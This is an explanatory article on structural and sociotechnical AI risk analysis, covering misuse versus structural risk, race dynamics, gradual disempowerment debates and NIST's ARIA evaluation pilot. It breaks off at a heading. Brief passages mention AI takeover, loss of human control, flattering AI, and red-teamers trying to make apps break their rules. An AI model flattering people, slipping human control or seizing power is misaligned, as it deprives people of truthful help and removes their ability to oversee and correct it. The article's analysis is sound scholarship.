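# How governments and international bodies use structural and sociotechnical analysis of AI risk

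## What structural and sociotechnical risk analysis are

Structural analysis of AI risk is the study of how AI changes the incentives, power and institutions around it, and how these in turn make AI more or less dangerous. Sociotechnical analysis treats an AI system and the people, organisations and rules around it as a single system. Structural analysis draws on political science and economics, while sociotechnical analysis draws on research into how organisations work with machinery. Both start from the observation that technology can cause serious harm even when nobody intends it and nothing malfunctions. Governments and international bodies have adopted the vocabulary of both, but it is less clear whether they have adopted the analysis, and experts disagree about whether they should.

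### Misuse, accident and structure

In the late 2010s, most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse risk and accident risk. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses AI to do harm on purpose, for instance by faking a video of a politician. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system behaves in a way its makers or users did not intend. A common example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something.

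Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out a great deal. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They argued that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes: the person who misused the tool or the machine that failed. In their view, this leads policymakers to focus on remedies at that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, and to overlook chances to intervene earlier. They proposed considering structural risk as well. Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives, power or competition, or from how these shape AI, even when no one misuses a system and no system fails.

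Zwetsloot and Dafoe also proposed a test, which asks whether the risk would fall if one person or firm behaved better. Misuse risk falls if a would-be attacker loses access to a tool, and accident risk falls if an engineer takes more care. But in many situations the danger would stay about the same whatever any single party did, which means the cause is structural. They compared this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set the snow moving.

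Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which defines structural risks more tightly. They are harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its developer intended) or one system's safety controls. The paper sets these risks aside on the grounds that they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply. If a leading developer takes that view, the job falls largely to public bodies.

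One weakness of the test is that it is unclear who counts as one party. A legislature is one party, and it can substantially reduce a structural risk by passing a law that binds every firm. The test therefore makes more sense for those inside a competition than for those who set its rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures on everyone, though regulators often lack the money and skill to do so. No authority stands above competing countries, so they face a collective action problem, in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off.

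### Two directions of cause

Structural analysis addresses two questions. One is how AI affects structure, including whether it could push even competent and well-meaning decision-makers towards dangerous choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was nuclear deterrence, which rests on second-strike forces, the weapons a state could still use to retaliate after a nuclear attack. As long as both sides have them, neither gains by striking first. AI could improve data collection and processing so much that one state could track another's missiles, submarines and command systems, which used to be safe because they were hard to find. In a crisis, the exposed state would then have a reason to escalate before it lost its forces, even if it wanted only to defend itself. A war that began this way might involve no AI weapons, and the tracking software would have worked as intended, but AI would still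 have made the war more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is, and it is best read as an illustration of a mechanism.

The other question is how structure affects AI, and whether existing pressures cause harms that at first look like accidents or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to the engineers' decision to switch off emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

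The official account, published nine months after their essay, is more complicated. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. The software registered a coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency because it was concerned about false alarms. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told investigators this was because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated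 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. The factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

None of those explanations involves a rival. The evidence for competitive pressure comes from journalists. Business Insider's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* (2018) cites employees and documents to claim that part of the motive was to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a test ride. Business Insider also reported that Uber's cars struggled to go 13 miles between interventions by the backup driver, while Waymo was reporting over 5,500 miles and General Motors 1,200. This is decent evidence that the unit was under pressure, but weaker evidence that the brakes were switched off because of competition.

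The one-party test gives an awkward result here too. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the backup driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive driver would probably have had time to react, so one person behaving better could have saved Herzberg's life. But investigators also described this kind of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a mostly reliable machine to stop watching it. They listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. Replacing that driver may therefore leave the risk on the next shift much the same. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and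 decisions".

### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example of harm without misuse or malfunction. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen, according to the online summary of Bruno Derrick's talk *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. Britain's National Archives explain that planners everywhere believed the power that finished mobilising first would strike first and might win before the other side was ready. Every unit had to catch a particular train at a particular hour, and nobody could alter the schedule once mobilisation had begun. The trains ran as planned, but on Taylor's reading, a government that saw its neighbour mobilise could not risk waiting, and one that had begun mobilising could not easily stop.

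Historians dispute almost all of this. In *New Light on 1914?*, a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules overwhelmed diplomacy, partly because the continental governments had thought so little about what a settlement might contain. He adds that the danger of war itself drives states to compromise, so nobody can neatly separate escalation from bargaining. In reply, Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one and that the order of the mobilisations is a distraction. In *War Planning*, Hamilton emphasises the small groups of leaders who chose war in each country, and describes their war plans as improvised and constantly changing.

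This disagreement affects how the one-party test applies to 1914. The war is a very good example of structural risk if Taylor is right, but a poor one if Copeland is, because a different decision in Berlin would then have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged the debate and used the railways only to make the general point that a technology can do far-reaching damage while working as intended. An anecdote from the political scientist Robert Jervis, in the same forum, illustrates the kind of question they had in mind. Jervis teaches new students the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each act rationally both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Occasionally a student asks who put the people in this situation.

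Because cases like these have several causes, some writers treat structure as a way of looking at risks rather than a separate category of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online essay written in collaboration with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that any risk can have structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much of a given risk comes from incentives and how far changing them would help. A reader of the essay objected even to its description of the Uber crash as partly an accident, arguing that the engineers must have known their choice made the car less safe. Counting uses of the word "structural" is not enough to judge a government's work, because a ministry may examine incentives thoroughly under another name.

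### Sociotechnical analysis

The older sociotechnical tradition concerns organisations. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) summarises its premise that an organisation is a joint system of social elements, such as people and work practices, and technical ones, such as tools, which designers have to fit together. *The Missing Variable* (2025) applies this idea to AI risk, treating operators, organisational structures, work processes and the external environment as parts of the system, alongside hardware and software. Policy discussions usually refer to a broader definition from Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026), which views society and technology as one coherent system, so that neither makes sense without the other. Their institute, Data & Society, acknowledges that "sociotechnical" may be among the most misunderstood terms in AI policy.

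The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical" in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, because risk can emerge from the way technical features combine with how people use a system and in what setting. A notice on one of the framework's chapters, *Framing Risk* (2023), announces a revision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, lists a method called systems-theoretic process analysis in its glossary. An analyst using it looks at how parts, people and surroundings interact to cause an accident, as well as at broken components. Under a conceptual model published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, if data sets, models, organisational routines and professional training together produce a harm,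 each of them is a place to intervene.

Sociotechnical and structural analysis overlap a good deal. Both examine causes beyond the immediate one, and both tend to lead to remedies that cannot be implemented in code. Sociotechnical analysis focuses on one system in its setting, while structural analysis focuses on the incentives that act on many firms or states at once.

The Uber investigation was a sociotechnical analysis, though investigators didn't call it that. They examined how the software, the driver, the company's training and supervision, and the state's oversight combined in a single crash. A structural analyst would also ask whether any company that far behind Waymo would have felt the same temptation. The remedy would then be common rules for everyone who tests such cars, rather than better safety management at Uber. In practice the two kinds of analysis overlap, and the NTSB made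 recommendations to federal and state authorities as well as to Uber.

The nuclear case shows the difference between the two kinds of analysis more clearly. Someone who studied the tracking software inside one navy might find trained people using a reliable tool with proper procedures, and so no problems to report. The danger comes from how the tool changes the other side's calculations.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

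A third term, "systemic risk", causes more confusion than either of these because official texts use it in nearly opposite senses. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that arise from how AI's development and deployment change behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Their 2026 chapter on such risks covers labour markets and human autonomy. The European Union's AI Act instead defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots). Bengio and colleagues note this difference in their glossary.

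A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is a natural candidate for systemic risk under the EU's definition, while the international report classifies the same danger as malicious use. A slow loss of entry-level jobs as thousands of employers adopt AI is a systemic risk in the report but does not clearly fit the EU's definition.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "systemic" differently, for threats that no single actor intended and that emerge when AI is integrated into complex global systems. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by "structural." The paper also cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. Because "systemic risk" has more than one meaning, a government that reports progress on it may have done structural analysis or may have tested one company's model for dangerous abilities.

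### Who takes up a risk, and how far

Five kinds of public institution matter most here:

- Scientific panels assess evidence. The international report has an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and the United Nations has a scientific panel of its own.
- Standard setters, such as NIST, write methods that companies and agencies can follow.
- Regulators apply rules and can penalise those who break them.
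- AI safety or security institutes test models and advise governments. Britain's AI Security Institute also shares the secretariat of the international report.
- Ministries write national AI strategies and propose laws and budgets.

Their powers differ, so it is fair to expect different things of them. Bengio and colleagues, for example, deliberately make no policy recommendations. They can describe a risk in depth, but someone else has to assign responsibility for it.

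An institution can address a structural risk at four levels: it can mention the risk, analyse it, make someone responsible for it, or act on it. One invented example will illustrate all four. Suppose four firms in one country sell power grid operators AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision. Contracts go to whichever firm delivers first, so each firm cuts back its safety testing. If one firm resumed full testing, it would lose the next contract, and the grid would be hardly any safer.

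At first the ministry only mentions the risk, warning in one sentence of its national AI strategy that commercial pressure may weaken testing. A year later it collects the firms' testing records and finds that the typical test period has shrunk from twelve weeks to five, mostly in the months after a competitor's launch. It then works out what a common minimum would cost. This is analysis, because it traces how the pressure works and compares a remedy with doing nothing. Next, parliament makes the risk a duty of the energy regulator by passing a law that requires it to review testing times every year and to respond if they fall below a safe level. Others can now hold the regulator to account. Finally, the regulator takes action by imposing an eight-week minimum on all four firms and blocking a delivery that fell short.

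Real institutions do not always follow this order. A parliament can create a duty without any analysis, and a regulator can go years without acting on a clear duty. Action can also fail. The eight-week rule, for example, might drive buyers to a foreign supplier that tests for two weeks.

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about where governments should focus, and four positions dominate the debate. Some want public institutions to study incentives and power directly, because competition can defeat safeguards that work well on a single system. Others would start by assessing each system where people use it, in hospitals, offices and welfare agencies. A third group would focus on the capabilities of the most powerful models, which evaluators can test before release. Many governments put national competitiveness and independence first, and see falling behind other countries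 in AI as the greater danger.

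## The case for studying incentives and power

People who want governments to study incentives and power directly argue that a regulator can test a model, order its developer to fix it and punish whoever misuses it, but the pressure that produced the faults will still be there when the next model arrives. Somebody has to study that pressure, and staff who examine one system at a time are unlikely to do so.

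*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies this argument to infrastructure. Francisco Herrera, a computer scientist at the University of Granada, accepts that a single AI tool should be safe, accurate and fair, but argues that once other organisations arrange their work around an AI platform, a government also needs to know who depends on it, who profits from it and how hard it would be to replace. A platform could pass every safety test and still leave a country dependent on a foreign supplier. Herrera calls these propositions conceptual and leaves testing them to later research. The same caution applies to most of the arguments for this position.

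### Kilian's categories and drivers

Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute offers a more detailed framework in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024). Kilian argues that most AI risks have structural roots, and divides these into structural causes that come before the AI hazard, AI systems that change structures, and harmful feedback loops.

Kilian's main example of a structural cause is the open-source norm. Programmers have long shared their code, and some AI companies do the same with powerful models by letting anyone download them. Once a model is released this way, the developer can't recall it, even if a dangerous flaw turns up, and a little further training can remove its safeguards. A state might then build the model into its defences without knowing about the flaw. Kilian also sees a serious case for openness, since the alternative may leave powerful AI with a few companies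 or armies, and he treats openness as a matter of degree.

Sometimes an AI system changes the structure around it. Kilian describes how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons in under six hours. When a capability like that becomes easy to obtain, it changes who can threaten whom. His other main example is weaker. He writes that many people believe social media algorithms contributed to the results of the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election, but a widespread belief is poor evidence of an effect. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), says disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little impact on election results so far.

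Kilian's remaining category, feedback loops, overlaps with the other two. He concedes that it is hard to say whether structure or technology came first, because each keeps changing the other. His categories are therefore more useful as a reminder to consider a hazard's causes and possible consequences than as a way to classify hazards.

He identifies trust, power and incentives as the drivers of all three categories. Each affects individuals, organisations, states and the world, and trouble at one level can spread to another. In one of his examples, individuals who distrust the news use cheap propaganda tools to run disinformation campaigns, states respond with AI-written messages of their own, and people everywhere have less reason to believe what they read. In another, a state that doubts a rival's restraint puts untested AI into its strategic defences, which could upset the military balance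 and, at worst, lead to a global conflict.

The levels help an official decide where to intervene. A rule for one company will achieve little if the pressure on that company comes from a foreign government. But the drivers are defined loosely enough that two analysts could easily classify the same event differently. Kilian, for instance, treats a company that skips safety standards under market pressure as a problem of trust, while most economists would probably call it a problem of incentives.

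### The race loop, step by step

Kilian's clearest example of a feedback loop is the race to develop AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI developer fears that a competitor will get ahead, so it launches its own system early and may cut back on safety work.
2. The new system has abilities that matter for espionage, cyberattack or war, and governments decide they can't afford to fall behind.
3. They put public money into AI, and some try to slow their rivals down.
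4. Rival governments distrust these moves and respond with investment and restrictions of their own.
5. Public money and military demand make it more valuable to be ahead, which gives developers another reason to launch early.

The evidence is strongest for the steps between states. Kilian points to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces and deepened distrust in the West. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. A black market in those chips followed, and China sped up its efforts to make its own. Each government could cite the other's behaviour to justify its next move.

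Claims about what happens inside the companies are mostly inferences. Kilian says competition can lead developers to "potentially cut corners on AI safety" and that public investment is "perhaps accelerating deployment schedules". To confirm the effect of competition, an investigator would need to compare a developer's testing before and after a competitor's launch and rule out other reasons for any change. The Uber crash shows how hard that is, since competition's role in it is still unclear even after a full investigation.

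A critic can also accept every step and deny that the loop grows out of control. If an early launch leads to state spending that adds half as much competitive pressure as the launch itself, and each later turn adds half as much as the one before, the total levels off at twice the original pressure. If each turn adds as much as the one before, the pressure grows without limit. Bales likewise says that loops are most worrying when the effect fades slowly or not at all. Kilian does not estimate how fast it fades, although he proposes an index of structural risk that would track some of the surrounding trends.

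The loop may also weaken the institutions that could interrupt it. A government in a hurry buys from the few companies that have leading systems and becomes dependent on them. Kilian calls this a subtle form of state capture. He adds that journalists and watchdogs often lack the access or expertise to examine such systems, especially in defence, where much of the work is secret.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes a feedback loop that could develop inside a ministry. Officials ask a language model for help with a problem too complicated for them, such as long-term housing policy, and for the same reason they can't easily tell whether its advice was wrong. They come to trust the model, see less need to check it and use it more, and other departments take the increased use as a sign that it works.

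Toby Pilditch, who is also at the Transformative Futures Institute, documents the demand for such tools but infers much of the rest. He wrote in 2024 that there was no positive evidence that models outperformed people at this kind of reasoning, and models have improved greatly since then. The loop could continue despite that improvement, because it depends on whether officials can tell good advice from bad. Pilditch also points out that such loops are neutral in themselves. If the advice is good, the same process will spread a useful tool.

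### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the structural argument much further in *Position*, a paper better known as "gradual disempowerment", after the process it describes. They claim that humanity could permanently lose control of its own future without any AI system seizing power.

People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't run without them. Firms need workers, culture has always needed people to create it and pass it on, and states need their citizens' labour, which gives rulers a reason to look after them. If AI can do all this work better or more cheaply, that second kind of influence disappears. People might still vote and shop, but these institutions would have much less need to respond.

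Losses in one area can worsen losses in others. A state that no longer relies on its citizens' work has less reason to represent them, and it can use AI to shape what they believe, which makes it harder for them to organise in response. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be global and irreversible, and might end in human extinction if people can no longer secure the resources they need to live.

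Better alignment of each AI system wouldn't necessarily help. If a bank, a newspaper and a tax office all replaced their staff with AI systems that did exactly what managers asked, every manager would save money. But the bank would pay no wages, the newspaper would have no reporters who might object to a story, and the tax office would have no clerks who could refuse an improper order. A manager who kept the human staff would have higher costs than competitors and might not last long.

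*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many AI systems at once. In the pathway it maps, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford the basics. Much of the remedy depends on how society integrates AI and whether it meets people's needs, so that work falls to governments rather than developers.

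Only the beginning of this process is observable. AI has taken over some tasks, and companies and governments have reasons to hand it more. The prediction that AI will replace nearly all human work is an inference, and the prediction that people will then lose their influence is a further one. Retired people are an obvious counterexample to the second, since they do little paid work yet have considerable political power in many democracies. But those countries still need younger people's labour, so retired people's influence is weak evidence about what would happen in a state that needed no human labour.

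### What critics deny

The most detailed published reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes. Davidson accepts that wages could disappear but argues that income from capital would still go to human owners. AI could invest on their behalf, and if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. People with money would also still decide which cultural products succeed, even if AI made all of them. Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

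He therefore expects power to become concentrated among fewer people. He guesses that the chance of all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Jan Kulveit answered in the discussion below the notes that property rights and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, so Davidson's economic safeguard increases reliance on the political one. Davidson objected that people's income already depends on the state today. Another participant replied that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing. I think that reply succeeds, at least for people who own little.

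Kulveit also thinks Davidson's account of culture gets the order wrong, because culture largely determines what consumers want. An AI that produces most of what people read and watch would shape their demand as well as supply it. For the state, he uses Britain's tax authority as an example of how legal ownership can outlast real control by centuries. It still collects revenue in the monarch's name, but the present king has almost no say in the taxes or how the money is spent, whereas medieval kings had a large say in the taxes and could spend the proceeds.

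Another reader pointed out that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by a few prudent surrenders. The objection seriously weakens the idea that power slipped away unnoticed, but not Kulveit's point about formal ownership.

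In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that critics tend to move the problem from one system to another. When asked about the economy, they say the state can regulate it, and when asked about the state, they say culture can influence it. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of these systems would be losing their need for people at the same time. A defence of one system therefore can't simply assume that the others are healthy, though it doesn't follow that they will all fail.

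Davidson also suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that a company can design its AI systems to share information and pursue one strategy, while millions of personal AIs would serve people who want different things. Individuals could have excellent advice and still lose influence to organisations that coordinate better.

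Davidson tries to build the strongest version of the argument he criticises. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop offering AI that tells them unwelcome truths, and governments favour systems that justify their own competitive choices. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely on the scale the argument requires.

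Davidson agrees that markets and competition could strip most people of power without anyone plotting to take it. That would be a structural risk even if a small elite stayed firmly in charge, and testing individual models would not reveal it. Governments therefore have reason to study this process even if the dispute remains unsettled and the much more speculative claim about extinction proves wrong.

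Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues describe only loops that make matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. People have often fought back against new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and more recently Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. A single worldwide outcome also seems unlikely to Jedlička, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy would each affect how AI spreads.

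His examples show that resistance is likely, but they give less reason to think it works. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also warns that the conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced could be severe. If he is right, governments need more social analysis than Kulveit and colleagues supply.

### When several harms interact

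Bales reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI replaces nearly everyone. He asks whether several lesser harms could combine into an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His scenario does not begin with a single all-powerful state or company, and it excludes changes too fast for people to follow and AI agents with limitless ambitions.

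The argument has three parts. AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth. These harms interact, so they do much more damage together than they would separately. The combined damage is large enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe.

Most of the work falls to the claim about interaction. Bales argues that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with all the others, and he describes four ways this could happen:

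- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience. Covid left Britain's health system with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Wealthy people could buy protection from the damage, and so have less reason to use their influence to stop it.
- Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

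From there he sees three routes to catastrophe. Power could become concentrated in a few hands and stay there. Competing groups could hand so many decisions to AI that nobody remains in control. Or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthier one would have prevented.

The evidence for the separate harms is real but uneven. For example, the WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, but it was not an AI attack, so it only indicates the scale of damage possible. The interactions between the harms are plausible, and Bales can cite historical work on inequality and instability to support them. He calls the final step speculative.

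He also deliberately leaves out much of what could go right. AI might strengthen cyber defence or make governments more capable, and a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms too. This is reasonable in a study of how things could go badly wrong, just as an engineer might study how a spacecraft could fail. A finance ministry therefore can't use the argument to estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

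Even so, a government could act on the claim about interaction while rejecting the claim about catastrophe. Most states assign responsibility for cyberattacks, employment and elections to separate bodies. Each body can assess the risk in its own area competently and still underestimate the total, because it assumes that the others are coping.

### What this position asks of institutions

One request is to include social scientists on the bodies that advise governments about AI. Computer scientists can judge what a model can do, but they have no special knowledge of how voters, workers or rival states will react to it. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Expectations about AI could have similar effects, whether or not they are accurate. He argues that existing scenarios draw only superficially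 on sociology, economics and history, and a panel without people from those fields would probably repeat the mistake.

Institutions would also have to study indirect effects before they act. A ministry that plans to subsidise a national AI company would ask how foreign governments might respond, and whether it could later switch to another supplier. Kilian recommends foresight methods, including computer simulations and games in which officials play out a crisis. He expects these to show which policies would work in several plausible futures and which in only one, but not to predict particular events.

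Davidson questions the urgency of this research, arguing that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and that they will have better AI to help them when it arrives. His argument is a good reason to avoid expensive remedies now, but a weaker reason to delay the research, because early choices can be hard to undo. Jedlička points to Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks and shaped the network long afterwards. Herrera worries that countries will become similarly tied to AI infrastructure they don't control.

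The most demanding request is coordinated rules that bind all competitors at once. Kilian's suggestions include pauses at set stages of development. Davidson, despite his doubts about gradual disempowerment, is fairly optimistic about coordination because only a few states and companies lead in AI, and governments can regulate the companies. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that cooperation also requires agreeing on who gets what, and that there is often no obviously correct way to divide the gains. Two governments could both prefer a shared testing rule to a race and still fail to agree on one, because whichever is ahead will want terms that preserve its lead.

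## The case for assessing AI where it is used

Rules that bind every competitor could take years to negotiate, and hospitals, employers and welfare agencies are already using AI. Another group of researchers would start by assessing AI in those places. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system of software, staff, managers and rules. A test of the model covers only one part of that system, so even a perfect score can't show that people will be safe once an organisation uses the model.

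Suppose two hospital wards use the same software to warn nurses about patients who may have a dangerous infection. On one ward, a nurse checks every warning within minutes. The other is short of staff, and its nurses have started to ignore the warnings because they can't keep up. The software is equally accurate on both wards, but patients on the understaffed ward are in more danger. A mediocre model, on the other hand, may do little harm if the people using it catch its mistakes.

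*Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes two real examples from public services. In both, a promising system had problems with approvals, access to data, staffing and how it fitted people's work, none of which a test of the model would have revealed. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, draws on other people's research to reach a similar conclusion, that governments benefit from AI only if they also change their routines and lines of responsibility. This evidence is mostly about projects that stall or disappoint, so it supports the claim about safety less well than the claim that model tests miss a lot.

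### Safety as a property of the whole system

The idea is older than modern AI. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to examine each part of a plant, work out how it could fail and add up the results. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, explain that this works badly when people and software can interact in many different ways. The discipline of system safety grew out of this problem and treats safety as an emergent property, one that exists only in the combination of parts. A traffic jam is also emergent, because nobody could find it by inspecting a single car.

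Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology brought this tradition to AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe draws seven lessons from the work of Nancy Leveson, the engineer who pioneered system safety, and argues that organisations have to build safety into their technical, social and institutional arrangements together. Dobbe later criticised the first International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The report's definition of system safety includes organisational structures and human factors, so the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone applies that definition.

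Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science adviser, added the political argument that technologists alone should not decide which risks count and whose values a safe system should serve. They made it in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. An engineer can estimate how often a benefits system makes mistakes, but has no special authority to say whether it is worse to pay a fraudulent claim or to cut off an honest family.

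### Three layers of testing

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this view into a three-layer scheme. At the capability layer, evaluators test the AI system and its components, for example by checking its answers or its training data. At the human interaction layer, they study what happens when people use the system, including whether it works for different groups and whether users trust it too much. At the wider impact layer, they study effects on society, the economy and the environment.

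In the case of misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a chatbot gets facts wrong. Evaluators have to study users to learn whether anyone believes the errors, because that depends on who is using the chatbot, for what purpose, and whether the product labels its output clearly. Whether the errors damage public trust in the news depends on conditions outside the product, such as whether a country has fact-checkers and news sources that people believe.

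Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, but some are harder to assess than others. Some effects on users appear only after months, and *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* argues that tests of single responses miss harms that build up over a long relationship with a chatbot. Wider impacts are even harder to measure because many other things affect a society at the same time. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the direct effects may remain unknown until after release, and suggest using forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies in the meantime.

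They also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few looked at human interaction or wider impact. Coverage was patchy even within popular topics. Of 83 evaluations of how AI systems represent social groups, 60 covered only text, and 17% dealt with associations between gender and occupation. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues then ran a more systematic search (*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, 2024), which found over 200 evaluations and the same pattern. Much of the team was the same, so this was not an independent check. They suggest the pattern is partly due to convenience, because AI researchers are used to automated benchmarks and anyone can send questions to a commercial model.

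Later evidence suggests that developers have not filled the gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The researchers scored each one from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that difference arises because the team searched for outside studies topic by topic, whereas a developer's report counted even if it ignored a topic.

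The trend is stronger evidence, since it compares developers with their own past practice. Reuel and colleagues found that developers had become less forthcoming about bias and environmental impact. An interviewee from one company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This looks very much like the kind of incentive structural analysts worry about. But a developer can assess all seven topics without knowing how anyone will use the model, so the study doesn't measure how much testing takes place at the other two layers.

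Recent papers describe the problem as unsolved. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that capability benchmarks still dominate, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reports that monitoring after release is largely absent. People developing alternatives have some interest in describing the gap as wide, but the earlier counts make their description plausible.

The clearest change is that a government body, NIST, has tried a broader approach. It cited the three-layer paper in its plan for a pilot called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and planning trips. NIST tested the applications with preset prompts, asked some people to try to make them break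 their rules, and asked others to use them realistically.

NIST (2025) published example risk scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. Annotators answered five of the same questions about the preset prompts and the realistic use. Averaged over those five, a trip planner scored 0.7 with preset prompts and 2.1 in realistic use, while a meal planner scored 6.3 and 2.8. The test method can therefore change the score a great deal, in either direction. But the presence of real people didn't necessarily cause the difference. The meal planner's preset prompts may have been harder than what most people ask, since they mentioned a nut allergy and coeliac disease, and one asked for burgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

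The pilot also stopped at the human interaction layer, because observing people plan meals provides no evidence about the labour market. NIST followed it in September 2026 with a manual for planning similar evaluations. Judged by uptake, this work counts as analysis, because no developer has to act on the results.

### A hazard analysis of the Dutch benefits scandal

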